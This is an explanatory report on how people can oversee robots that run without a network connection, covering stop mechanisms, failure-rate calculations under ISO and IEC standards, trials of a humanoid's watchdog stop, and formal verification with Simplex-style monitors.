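# Human oversight of autonomous robots that work without a network connection in hospitals, factories and homes

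## What a robot without a network connection is, and who can still oversee it

An offline robot chooses and carries out its actions without a link to the internet or a remote operator, either temporarily or permanently. Some robots work this way because the signal is poor, others because their owners want no outside connection. Human oversight of such a robot means checking it before use, watching it at work, stopping it when something goes wrong and finding out afterwards what it did.

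Moxi, a robot made by the Austin company Diligent Robotics, carries medication from hospital pharmacies to wards. Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* describes it as a wheeled machine of about 300 pounds with a single arm. Its wireless link is used for data collection, emergency response and remote diagnosis, according to UT Austin's *Improving Connectivity in Autonomous Robots for Healthcare Applications*. If the Wi-Fi drops in a corridor between two wards, the wheels, cameras and battery still work, but a technician at the manufacturer can no longer see the robot, steer it or order it to halt. Other connections may survive. When Relay Robotics installs its own hospital delivery robot, for example, it sets up the lifts to communicate with the robot. If that signal stays inside the building, it is a local link, meaning a wired or radio connection within the site, which can exist without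 internet access.

The nearest nurse is now best placed to step in. She becomes the supervisor, the person responsible for watching the robot and intervening, though she may not know it. She can press the emergency stop, usually a button. The robot may stop automatically before she acts, either through a protective stop when someone comes too close or through a watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop when an expected signal fails to arrive. Any of these should bring the robot to a safe state, such as standing still with the motors off. The event log, a record of sensor readings, decisions and interventions stored on the robot, should later show why it stopped.

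Manufacturers differ on whether a robot should stop when it loses its signal. Factory robots that lose their "heartbeat" (a regular signal confirming the link) while moving between Wi-Fi access points typically make a failsafe stop, which protects workers but interrupts production (Manufacturing Today, 2026). Cleaning robots keep working. Gausium, a manufacturer, explains in *Commercial Cleaning Robots Without Internet* (2026) that its robots navigate, avoid obstacles and follow stored routes using their own computers, so an outage does not affect the cleaning. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it covers supervision less fully than cleaning. During an outage, staff also lose live status updates and the ability to stop the robot remotely.

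### Degrees of disconnection

"Offline" covers at least four conditions, each of which removes different checks. In the table, a cloud model is one that runs on remote servers, and fleet telemetry is the status data that many robots send to one dashboard. The entries describe what is technically possible; individual products may offer less.

| Condition | Remote stop and remote operation | Cloud model | Fleet telemetry | Updates |
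|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief loss of signal | Gone for seconds or minutes | Gone for the same time | A gap, which the robot may fill later | Delayed |
| No internet, working local link | Possible from inside the site, if commands bypass the cloud | Gone | Reaches an on-site server, if there is one | Staff install them |
| Deliberate isolation | Possible from inside the site; the manufacturer has no access | Gone, unless the site hosts the model itself | Stays on site | Staff install them, when the site chooses |
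| No link at all | Gone | Gone | Nothing until someone collects the log | Only by physical access |

Robots commonly lose their connection for short periods. Spot, the four-legged inspection robot from Boston Dynamics, may start its day on a wired dock, walk through a building on Wi-Fi and go outdoors on 5G. With a conventional set-up, it loses its connection to the operator each time it changes network. After deploying more than 1,000 of these robots, the company built software that moves traffic between networks without breaking the connection. This helps only where there is a network. Gausium lists the usual dead zones: basements, dense metal racking, outdoor yards, and the middle of large halls whose access points are on the walls. A site can find all of these with a phone before the robot arrives and decide in advance who will watch the robot there.

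When the internet is down but the local link still works, whether a command reaches the robot depends on the route it takes. Gausium's robots need a connection to start or end a run remotely, and the company provides task scheduling through its cloud platform. With such a design, a supervisor in the same building might not be able to stop the robot from the app on her phone, but a stop signal sent over the building's own wiring or radio would still reach it.

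Isolation by choice is easier to plan for because it is expected. Some Boston Dynamics customers allow internet traffic only to a specific list of websites. In hospitals and homes, privacy is often the motive. *Embodied AI with Foundation Models for Mobile Service Robots* (Lisondra, Benhabib and Nejat, 2025) lists privacy, delay and unstable connections as reasons why continuous reliance on remote servers is often infeasible. But isolation prevents the manufacturer from seeing a fault develop across its fleet, and someone on site has to install every correction.

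When a robot has no link of any kind, only a person within reach of it can oversee it. Gausium's manual procedure for an outage is to read the robot's display, walk the route to confirm that it is running, write down what it finished and where it stopped, and compare the notes with the uploaded data once the connection returns. That data may never arrive, because manufacturers differ on whether their robots upload activity from an offline period. Gausium adds that a supervisor can check one location on foot, but not twenty.

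### Which layers run on the robot

A current robot that follows spoken instructions can have four layers of control. A reasoning model plans the task, checks whether it is safe and calls on the second layer, a vision-language-action model (VLA). The VLA is a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. A movement controller then converts those movements into motor commands fast enough to keep the robot balanced and its grip steady. The fourth layer, the safety controller, is separate from the other three. It has its own inputs, such as a laser scanner or a stop button, and can cut the motors whatever commands the models above it send. Engineers call its tasks safety functions. If one fails, the risk of injury rises, so engineers calculate and certify the reliability of each one.

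Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement of control software for the company's humanoid, describes three layers. The top layer "reasons slowly about goals", the middle one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and the bottom one issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. The bottom layer has to run on the robot because there is no time for a round trip to a data centre between commands. It is still unclear how much of the upper two layers fits on board.

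Since 2025, a whole VLA has been able to fit on a robot. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) presented one from Google DeepMind that is designed for two-armed robots and suits places with "intermittent or zero connectivity". Running the model on the robot made it somewhat less capable. After adaptation to new tasks with fewer than 100 examples, it succeeded in about 68% of attempts in the company's own tests, compared with 80% for the larger Gemini Robotics model.

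Google DeepMind released the successor in July 2026. Its model card (a maker's summary of a model's uses and limits), *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists text, images and the robot's joint readings as inputs, and numbers that specify actions as outputs. On robots new to the model, success rates rose with more hours of practice data, reaching 75.6% on the Dexmate and 53.3% on the SO101, compared with 33.3% and 6.7% respectively for the first version. About one attempt in four still failed on the Dexmate, though controlling an unfamiliar robot is a hard test. Google DeepMind offers the model only to selected testers, has evaluated it mainly on standing two-armed robots, and recommends pairing it with a reasoning model, low-level controllers and hardware safety mechanisms.

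That recommendation is hard to follow offline. The matching reasoning model plans tasks lasting several minutes. It can also bring the robot to a safe stop when a person comes too close, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists the model as distributed only through an interface that developers call over the internet. A robot running On-Device 2 that loses its connection can therefore still move its arms, but without the model that judges whether they should move. Its owner would need another reasoning model on board, or would have to rely on the safety controller and whoever is in the room. The terms of use also prohibit using the reasoning model for safety-critical work, and they name healthcare as an example.

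Other makers divide the work differently. *Three-tier humanoid robot architecture shift opens edge AI opportunities* (Liao, 2026) reports that the humanoid industry is converging on a "big brain, small brain" design, with computing moving from the cloud to the robot. New Equipment Digest's *Helix* reports that Figure's first Helix model, from 2025, ran entirely on processors in the robot. 1X's *Developing NEO’s AI Using NVIDIA’s Robotics Platform* (2026) says the company's home humanoid, NEO, runs large neural networks for perception, reasoning and control on its own computer "while minimizing reliance on external computers". That wording allows for some reliance, and in 2025 The Robot Report described NEO's movement model as running on board and its language model for voice control as running elsewhere. If 1X has kept that split, a household that loses its internet also loses spoken commands,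 presumably including a spoken "stop".

Independent timings show that on-board performance is still uneven. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, ran 18 open VLAs on two compact computers suited to robots. A VLA returns its actions in a batch, or "chunk", which the robot carries out before it calls the model again. To keep up with a robot that executes an action every 50 milliseconds, a model must average less than 50 milliseconds of call time per action. Without optional speed-ups, ten of 19 configurations managed this on one of the computers, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor. Single calls took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. The difference depended on how many steps a model needs to generate its actions, and model size explained almost none of it. Two models that write out their reasoning before acting spent about 91% of each call on that text, which suggests why designers are tempted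 to leave reasoning to a data centre.

A model that keeps up in this sense may still react too slowly to a person. One widely used model, π0.5, returns 50 actions at a time. At 50 milliseconds each, that is 2.5 seconds of movement planned from a single view of the scene, and somebody can walk into the robot's path in less time than that. Planning fewer actions at a time lets the model check the scene more often, but each call to the model then has to finish sooner.

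Smaller demonstrations have also run robot models entirely on board. Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LiteVLA-Edge*, ran a compact vision-language-action (VLA) model offline at about 6.6 calls a second on an older Jetson. They claim only that the timing is feasible and leave task performance for later. In *History-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Visual Token Pruning for Efficient Vision-Language Navigation* (2026), a walking robot navigated from spoken-style prompts with all computing on board. It took 1.43 seconds to produce four actions, or 1.25 after the researchers trimmed the visual input, and it stopped at noticeably varying distances from its target.

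### What is new about a learned controller

Industrial arms have welded car bodies without the internet for decades, running programs stored in a cabinet beside them. Parada acknowledged in a 2026 announcement that most robots still run fixed sequences or follow a remote human's controls. An engineer can step through a fixed program and write down every position the arm will visit.

Nobody can test a VLA on every possible input. Each call in Xu and colleagues' benchmark took two images of 256 by 256 pixels, or roughly 393,000 numbers at three colour values per pixel, plus the robot's joint readings and a sentence. A good result in one place also doesn't automatically carry over to another. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes.

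A conventional robot that reacts to its sensors also meets situations its programmers never listed, but when it does something odd, an engineer can trace the movement to a line of code and change it. Figure's bottom layer, a network of 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers set by training), replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for whole-body movement. Even that robot's balance now depends on a network that engineers cannot read line by line.

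### Four tasks, and the people present to do them

Overseeing an offline robot involves four tasks: verifying it before use, monitoring it at work, intervening when it goes wrong, and reviewing events afterwards. Verification can use any connection available before the robot starts. Review can wait until someone retrieves the event log, if the robot kept one. Monitoring and intervention have to happen while the robot is working, so without a connection, software on the robot (also called a monitor) and people nearby must do them.

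The people who can oversee a robot without a network connection differ more between factories, hospitals and homes than the robots do. A factory can put a trained operator beside the machine, with a wired stop button and authority to halt the line. In a hospital, the nearest person is often a clinician with patients to look after. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse near Seattle, told Proof News that Moxi eventually needed a handler to accompany it. Robotics researcher Laurel Riek told the same outlet that health workers end up babysitting such machines, charging them or freeing them when they get stuck. A home has no operator. Merritt (2026) reports that 1X announced preorders for NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. NEO's supervisor will be whoever is home, which could be an adult in another room, a visitor or a child.

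Several kinds of evidence bear on whether these people can do the four tasks. Gao and colleagues distinguish evidence about a robot's behaviour from mechanisms that constrain it. A hundred successful runs therefore support a different claim from a scanner that cuts the motors. An engineering calculation can give the distance an arm travels before it halts, but it assumes that the sensor detected the person. Mathematical proofs cover every case within their assumptions, which the real floor, load or camera may not meet. Laboratory tests of monitors measure detection and false-alarm rates for the tasks tested, but these rates may differ in another building. Experiments on supervisors measure how people respond in the study, and a short session cannot show how a nurse responds after six months with the same robot. Records from robots in use contain only the injuries and breakdowns that somebody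 reported, and seldom include the hours of operation needed to calculate a rate. A legal requirement establishes what a manufacturer or employer must do, but other evidence is needed to show whether they comply and whether compliance prevents injuries.

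## Calculations behind stopping a robot

A robot can stop safely without an internet connection. A sensor detects a reason to stop or a person presses a button, a controller evaluates the signal, and the system stops the robot. Engineers calculate how often each step will fail and how long it takes, and use the results to work out how close people may come. The method is well established for robot arms bolted to the floor and for wheeled vehicles. For walking robots, it fails at the last step, because a robot that has to balance can fall over when it stops.

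Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, applied the method to a two-legged humanoid, the Unitree G1 EDU, to test how far it applies. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor, in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor blocks most of the cell's edge, and a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anything crossing it, guards the open side. The curtain and an emergency stop button send signals to a fail-safe programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer built to detect its own faults. The PLC then sends the stop command to the robot over a wireless local link.

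### What triggers a stop, and how the machine brakes

Breaking the light curtain triggers a protective stop, and pressing the button triggers an emergency stop. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, the button is a supplement to the automatic protection. It helps only if a person notices the danger and presses it in time, and whether people do so has to be tested in experiments on supervisors rather than calculated.

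After either kind of stop, the PLC in the Siemens cell holds the robot still until an operator clears the curtain or releases the button and then confirms the restart on a control panel. Without this confirmation, the robot could restart with a person inside the cell, because a light curtain detects people only while they are crossing it. An offline robot therefore needs someone on site who knows how to reset it and has the authority to do so.

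The electrical standard EN 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once.
- **Category 1** keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes this stop on Digit, a humanoid made by the Oregon company Agility Robotics.
- **Category 2** also slows the machine under control, but leaves the power on so that the motors hold their position. *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety*, an anonymous online reference, gives the example of an arm that freezes when a person approaches and can resume on demand.

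In every category, the stop command has to bypass the model that chooses the robot's actions, because that model may be faulty or, as Xu and colleagues' timings showed, too slow. If a language model has to interpret a spoken "stop", the word is just another input, and no engineer could certify it as a safety function. A safety filter with mathematically proven guarantees may block a dangerous movement earlier, but the stop still has to work if the filter fails.

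Ding and colleagues applied this rule to their own robot, the G1. They gave it an on-board obstacle stop that uses a laser scanner, but left the stop out of their safety argument because they had not established its reliability or independence.

### Dangerous failures per hour

A dangerous failure is one that leaves a safety function unable to act when someone needs it. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, grades each function on five performance levels, from a to e, by the probability of such a failure per hour. Wieland (2018) lists level d as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour and level e, the highest, as below 10⁻⁷. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, a machine running continuously would fail dangerously about once in 1,100 years on average.

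To calculate the hourly probability of a dangerous failure, an engineer first decides how much redundancy the circuit has. A circuit with two independent channels can still work if one fails. The engineer then estimates how long each channel will run before a dangerous failure. For a part that wears out with use, such as a switch, this estimate is based on the number of operations it survives in testing and the share of its failures that are dangerous. The engineer also estimates diagnostic coverage, which is the fraction of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself, and how well the circuit resists failures with a common cause, such as a voltage surge that destroys both channels. The engineer uses these inputs to calculate the hourly probability for each step in the chain, then adds the probabilities together.

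Ding and colleagues use a Siemens worked example of an ordinary emergency stop as their reference. The stop's reaction step consists of two contactors, heavy electrical switches that cut power to the motors. The table gives the dangerous failures per hour under ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, a parallel standard with its own scale of safety integrity levels (SIL).

| Step | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
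| Detection: emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation: fail-safe PLC with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole chain | about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total dangerous failure rate under ISO 13849-1 is about one fourteenth of the limit for performance level e. It corresponds to one dangerous failure in roughly 136 million hours, or 15,500 years of continuous operation for one machine. A company running 10,000 such machines day and night would still expect one dangerous failure about every 19 months.

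The two standards give figures that differ by a factor of five for the same pair of contactors, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact values. The figures also cover only failures of the safety equipment, so they don't account for a light curtain that works perfectly but fails to protect anyone because it is in the wrong place.

None of these values applies to the humanoid cell, which has no contactors. It relies instead on the wireless link, a receiver program on the robot's own computer and Unitree's balancing software, and nobody has a failure rate for that combination. If detection and evaluation performed as in the reference example, they would contribute about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. To stay within the limit for level e, the robot's side could then fail dangerously no more than about once in 10.6 million hours.

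Nobody could establish that just by running robots, because 95% confidence would require about 32 million hours without a dangerous failure. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's customers have logged more than 65,000 hours with Digit, so the test would need nearly 500 times as many. Engineers don't have this problem with contactors because they can test a simple part to destruction thousands of times and calculate the rest.

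### Why a walking robot falls when the power goes

An industrial arm without power stays where its brakes hold it, and a wheeled cart comes to a halt. Both remain safe without energy or computation. A walking robot is on one foot for part of each step while its body is moving, so its motors have to keep correcting its balance. If it loses power, its joints can no longer hold it up. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* cites a safety engineer who said that one could crush a person as it fell.

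The safe state of such a robot is therefore a balanced stand, which it can hold only while its power supply, sensors and software all work. Cutting the power is the last resort in conventional machinery, but it creates a new hazard when a humanoid is in mid-stride. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch with existing standards the "fail-passive gap".

Balance also limits how hard the robot can brake. A robot arm is generally safer the faster it stops, as long as its mounting holds, but a humanoid that stops too abruptly can tip too far for its balance software to recover. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it usually has to finish the step first. Its stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride the command arrives, and a safety calculation has to use the longest stopping time.

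Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but customers' robots fell when communication with that controller failed. Later versions carry a safety PLC on board, which intervenes if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. When these versions lose communication, they make a category 1 stop, and heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* says the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. Automation World reports that the PLC's safety functions are at performance level d. Agility still judged this insufficient to guarantee people's safety and kept every deployed Digit behind barriers.

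Digit shows that an offline robot must have the equipment that brings it to its safe state on board. A local link can carry the request to stop, but the robot must also be able to stop safely without the link.

### Twelve lost connections

The G1's link used PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds safety checks to messages on an ordinary network. Each message carries a sequence number and a checksum, so the receiver can detect missing, repeated or corrupted messages. If no valid message arrives within 192 milliseconds, a watchdog timer expires and the robot has to stop and stand still.

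Ding and colleagues tested this by breaking the connection in four ways while the robot was moving. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the cable leading to it and halted the PLC. They ran each test three times. In all twelve trials the robot came to a stable, balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

The robot succeeded in all twelve trials, which is direct evidence that a humanoid can stop on its own when its supervising controller disappears. But the sample is small, and at 95% confidence the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. The paper does not break the trials down by phase of the stride, so they may have missed the moments when the robot is on one foot and stopping is hardest. The robot also handled only a small cube, within range of a single access point.

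The researchers planned trials in which someone would break the curtain or press the button while the robot was walking, picking up or putting down, but they report only timings from that part of the work. They leave four measurements to a follow-up study: how often the system stops without cause, how much of the working day it is available, how many lost messages it can tolerate and how stopping distance grows with walking speed. An interrupted robot may also leave the object it was handling in an unknown position.

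Nobody has certified the robot's part of the stop system. The program that receives the stop command runs on the G1's ordinary computer alongside the balancing software, so if that computer froze, both the watchdog and the balancing software could stop working.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's halt to a category 1 stop, but that kind of stop ends with the power off, and a standing G1 would then collapse. While the robot stands under power, its halt looks more like category 2. The researchers leave the classification open until someone has verified how the robot stops internally and when, if ever, it cuts its own power.

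### Turning seconds into metres

A light curtain has to stand far enough away that the robot stops before a person can reach it. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safety equipment, gives the minimum distance as

S = K · T + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand can pass between the beams before one registers it. The standard sets K at 1,600 millimetres a second for a walking person and 2,000 for a reaching hand. C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

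In the Siemens cell, most of T comes from the robot. The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the PLC's input module in up to 10 and its program in up to 40. The wireless message normally takes up to 39 milliseconds and the robot's receiver up to 20. The robot then takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the wireless link works normally. If the message is lost and the robot stops only when the 192-millisecond watchdog runs out, the total rises to about 1.27 seconds.

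With T at 1.1 seconds, K · T is 1,760 millimetres. C adds 128 millimetres, assuming the curtain detects objects 30 millimetres across. The curtain must therefore stand at least 1.89 metres from the nearest point the robot can reach. A fixed machine that stopped in 0.3 seconds would need only 0.61 metres.

A humanoid can also walk towards the person while it is stopping. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview in the Beijing Daily (北京日报). The last column of the table adds the distance a robot would cover if it kept walking at that speed until the last moment.

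| Stopping time | Distance for a robot that stays put | Distance if it walks towards the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s: the paper's worst case | 1.89 m | 2.44 m |
| 1.27 s: with the full watchdog delay | 2.16 m | 2.80 m |
| 1.3 s: the slowest stop after a lost connection | 2.21 m | 2.86 m |

All of these distances are longer than the cell's short side, so either the curtain would have to stand well outside the area the robot can reach, or the robot would have to stay away from the opening. Ding and colleagues restricted where the G1 could walk and how fast. They describe the formula's result as a bound that justifies the curtain's position, not as a certified distance, because T depends on uncertified balancing software.

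Each extra tenth of a second a robot takes to stop adds 16 centimetres to the distance it must keep from an approaching person, counting only the person's movement. A factory may have room for that distance, but a kitchen or a hospital corridor two metres wide does not.

### Slowing down near people, and limiting force

A fixed boundary wastes space when nobody is near it. ISO 10218, the industrial robot safety standard revised in 2025, and the related specification ISO/TS 15066 describe ways for robots and people to share an area. In one of them, speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down as the person approaches. A slower robot needs less distance to stop, so the person can come closer before a protective stop is necessary. In effect, the controller continuously repeats the distance calculation using current speeds.

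The rule on restarting can also differ. According to ISHN's summary of the 2012 American version of the standard, a robot in a monitored stop may resume by itself once the person has left the shared area. This is reasonable if the sensors cover the whole area, because they would still detect someone standing inside, but not if the only sensor is a light curtain, which detects people only as they cross it.

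The other method, power and force limiting, allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can hit or squeeze, based on what the human body can withstand. It still offers protection if the sensors miss someone, which makes it attractive for a robot working near untrained people.

At least one fixed robot arm already uses speed monitoring without a cage. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1, which can move at up to 10 metres a second and slows down when its built-in sensors detect something nearby, had been certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The company says all of the arm's safety functions meet level d. This is the maker's own announcement, although the testing company SGS issued the certificate. It suggests that a robot can have certified on-board detection of people that doesn't need a network.

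The certificate has limits because ISO 10218-1 treats a robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025). Whoever installs the arm still has to assess the tool it holds and the job it does, since even an arm that moves gently can cut someone if it is holding a blade. The standard also excludes consumer products and places open to the public, which rules out most homes and many hospital corridors.

Neither speed monitoring nor force limiting solves the problem of a humanoid falling. Speed monitoring can determine when the robot should stop, but the robot then has to stop without toppling. Force limits restrict what the joints do under power, so they don't limit the impact of a falling robot, which hits with its whole weight.

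### Kneeling, learned fallbacks and safety computers

Agility's proposed answer is to have the robot lower itself. Its Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is designed to work without barriers around it. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. If a person is some distance away, it moves aside or stands still. It may sit only when someone comes very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*.

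Kneeling reduces the energy of a fall, which is proportional to how far the robot's centre of mass drops. A robot that has lowered itself halfway would hit with about half the energy. This matters for a robot as heavy as Digit 5, which weighs 129 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A sitting robot may also need little or no power to stay upright, whereas a standing one has to keep balancing until somebody resets it. Digit 5's battery lasts about 90 minutes, so an offline robot left standing at the start of an unattended night shift could run out of power and fall before anyone arrived.

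But the robot still needs power, working software and time to kneel. To place a boundary around Digit 5, an engineer would have to know how long it takes to be safely seated after it detects a person, starting from the worst point in its stride.

The robot also has to detect the person. A separate safety controller triggers the response, but it relies on AI algorithms to recognise people from camera-type sensors. The stop may therefore depend on a learned model even if it bypasses the one that chooses the robot's tasks. The reliability calculation for switches and PLCs does not include the chance that such a model fails to detect someone crouching behind a pallet. Agility says that the performance of such models must be measurable and that it is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for using AI in safety functions. Velagapudi said the company is still building the evidence for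 the safety of Digit 5, which early customers should receive in the first half of 2027.

The German company Neura Robotics designed its 176-pound humanoid to try to recover when it loses its balance and, if it cannot, to collapse onto itself, its founder told Mint. That would keep the fall close to the robot's feet, but the robot might still hit anyone within arm's reach.

Researchers have also tried to predict when a humanoid is about to lose the ability to stop. Ding and colleagues describe a neural network, which several of them helped develop, that estimates whether the robot could still reach a balanced stand from its present position and movement. When the estimate indicates that the robot is about to lose this ability, a fallback controller takes over while it can still stop the robot. This method addresses the problem of timing within the stride and acts before the danger arises,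 whereas a light curtain responds only after someone has crossed it. However, the network's output is a probability learned from data, and Ding and colleagues say it does not by itself provide the failure rate or diagnostic coverage needed for certification. They suggest using it alongside other measures, such as limiting the robot's walking speed.

The chip maker Nvidia's Halos system for robots runs on a board called IGX Thor, which also handles Digit 5's detection of people. Nvidia says the board contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run AI models. This isolation would make a fault or overload in the AI less likely to disable the safety functions. Such a board could fix one weakness in the Siemens design, whose receiver for the stop command ran on a computer with no safety rating.

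Nvidia describes the island as "SIL 3 capable", but the island is only a component, and a robot containing it does not automatically have that rating. The robot's maker would still have to do the calculation for the whole chain, from the sensors to the motors, and show that the balancing software brings the robot to rest. The software Nvidia announced was available only for early access at the time. One part of Halos uses cameras mounted around the workplace, so a robot relying on it would need a working local link.

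Of these approaches, only the Siemens watchdog stop has been tested in published trials where a humanoid lost its connection, and there were twelve such trials. Kneeling looks like the most useful addition for a robot that may wait a long time for help, provided it works when the robot loses its connection as well as when a person appears. A safety-rated computer would make either response more dependable. Until a manufacturer can give a failure rate for the robot's balancing, the evidence better supports using a barrier around a large walking robot. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable than similar wheeled machines and pose a greater risk near people.

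### A standard due in 2028

Existing standards do not fully cover walking robots. ISO explained in its proposal for a new standard that the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must actively balance, while ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close that gap. It covers legged, wheeled and other industrial robots that could become unstable without power. Work began after approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the American trade association A3, told the outlet that publication was planned for about May 2028.

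The text is now a committee draft, and ISO lists it at the stage where national bodies have begun to comment. In September 2026, TecnoAndroid reported that the draft was still under committee review and that the 89 voting member countries would vote on it later. The requirements can therefore still change, and no company can yet certify a humanoid to the finished standard. A separate second part will cover integrating these robots into particular workplaces.

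The draft defines an industrial environment as a workplace that is closed to the public or restricts public access. A hospital's locked supply area might qualify, depending on the robot's purpose, but a corridor full of visitors would not. ISO also excludes household and medical robots, so the new standard will not cover a humanoid in a family kitchen even after 2028.

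## Mathematical proofs about robot behaviour and their assumptions

Formal verification can show, by mathematical proof, that a robot will never make a particular mistake in any situation the proof's assumptions allow. Tests cannot show this because they cover only the situations somebody tried. But the proof applies to a model of the robot, made up of equations for how it moves and rules for how its program responds. The proof can establish that the model meets a stated requirement but not that the model is realistic, as Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*.

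A mathematical proof about a robot's behaviour suits an offline robot because the guarantee does not depend on a network connection or an attentive supervisor. However, if conditions stop matching the model used in the proof, no remote engineer will notice.

### Proof before use and enforcement at work

Engineers can prove a property before anyone uses the robot, with as much time and computing power as they like and without adding anything to the robot. They can also enforce a property while the robot works, by giving it a small program that checks each command and blocks or replaces any that would break a rule. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous sites, recommends doing both, because the real surroundings may differ from those the designers assumed.

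An alert from an offline robot may reach nobody, so the program has to act on a violation as well as detect it.

### Checking every state of a small program

Model checking is an automatic way to prove a property before use. It suits the small supervisory program that decides when a robot may move. Suppose such a program has five modes (idle, moving, stopped, waiting for a reset, and faulty). It reads four yes-or-no signals: whether a person is near, whether someone is pressing the stop button, whether the local link works, and whether an operator has confirmed a restart. That makes 5 × 2⁴ = 80 combinations of mode and signals.

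The engineer writes the requirement as a formula, for example that after a stop the robot never moves until an operator confirms. The model checker then follows every possible step from every state the program can reach. If no step breaks the requirement, the engineer has a proof. Otherwise, the checker lists the steps that led to the violation. The link might drop while someone is pressing the button and return a second later, causing the program to resume its previous mode, a fault that testing the button and the link separately would miss.

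Each extra yes-or-no signal doubles the number of combinations. Twenty more signals would raise 80 combinations to about 84 million, which a computer can still handle, but larger programs soon have too many for any computer. Engineers call this state explosion. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) reduces the problem by analysing each component separately, under stated assumptions about its surroundings.

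This approach doesn't work for a VLA. Each call in the VLA-HWBench timings took in about 393,000 colour values. If each value has 256 levels, the number of possible inputs has roughly 947,000 digits. Checkers can sometimes treat many inputs as one group, but a VLA combines its inputs through billions of parameters, so it is hard to find large groups that all lead to the same movement. It is also unclear what an engineer would prove, because although "the button is pressed" is easy to write as a formula, nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a child.

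The white paper therefore recommends placing a "governor", a component that engineers can analyse, between a learned component and the motors.

### Simplex: an untrusted controller with a trusted backup

The Simplex design is an early version of this idea. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way for factories to install new control software without risking a shutdown. The design pairs an unverified main controller that does the job well but may contain errors with a verified fallback controller that may be slow or clumsy. A monitor switches control of the machine between them according to a set rule.

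In a robot, each control cycle would run as follows:

1. The main controller, which could be a VLA, proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the robot could be by the next decision if it carried out that command.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the robot safe from there, the command goes to the motors.
4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the fallback controller takes over.

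*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The instructor has to brake while there is still room to stop. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) formalises this with a set of recoverable states, from which the fallback controller can always keep the machine within its limits, even allowing for its momentum. A common switching rule shrinks this set by a margin that depends on how quickly the machine's state can change and the time until the next decision.

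Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls without constant correction. They invited audience members to change the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs. They reported that the changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse. Like a walking robot, the pendulum falls without power, so the fallback has to be a working controller.

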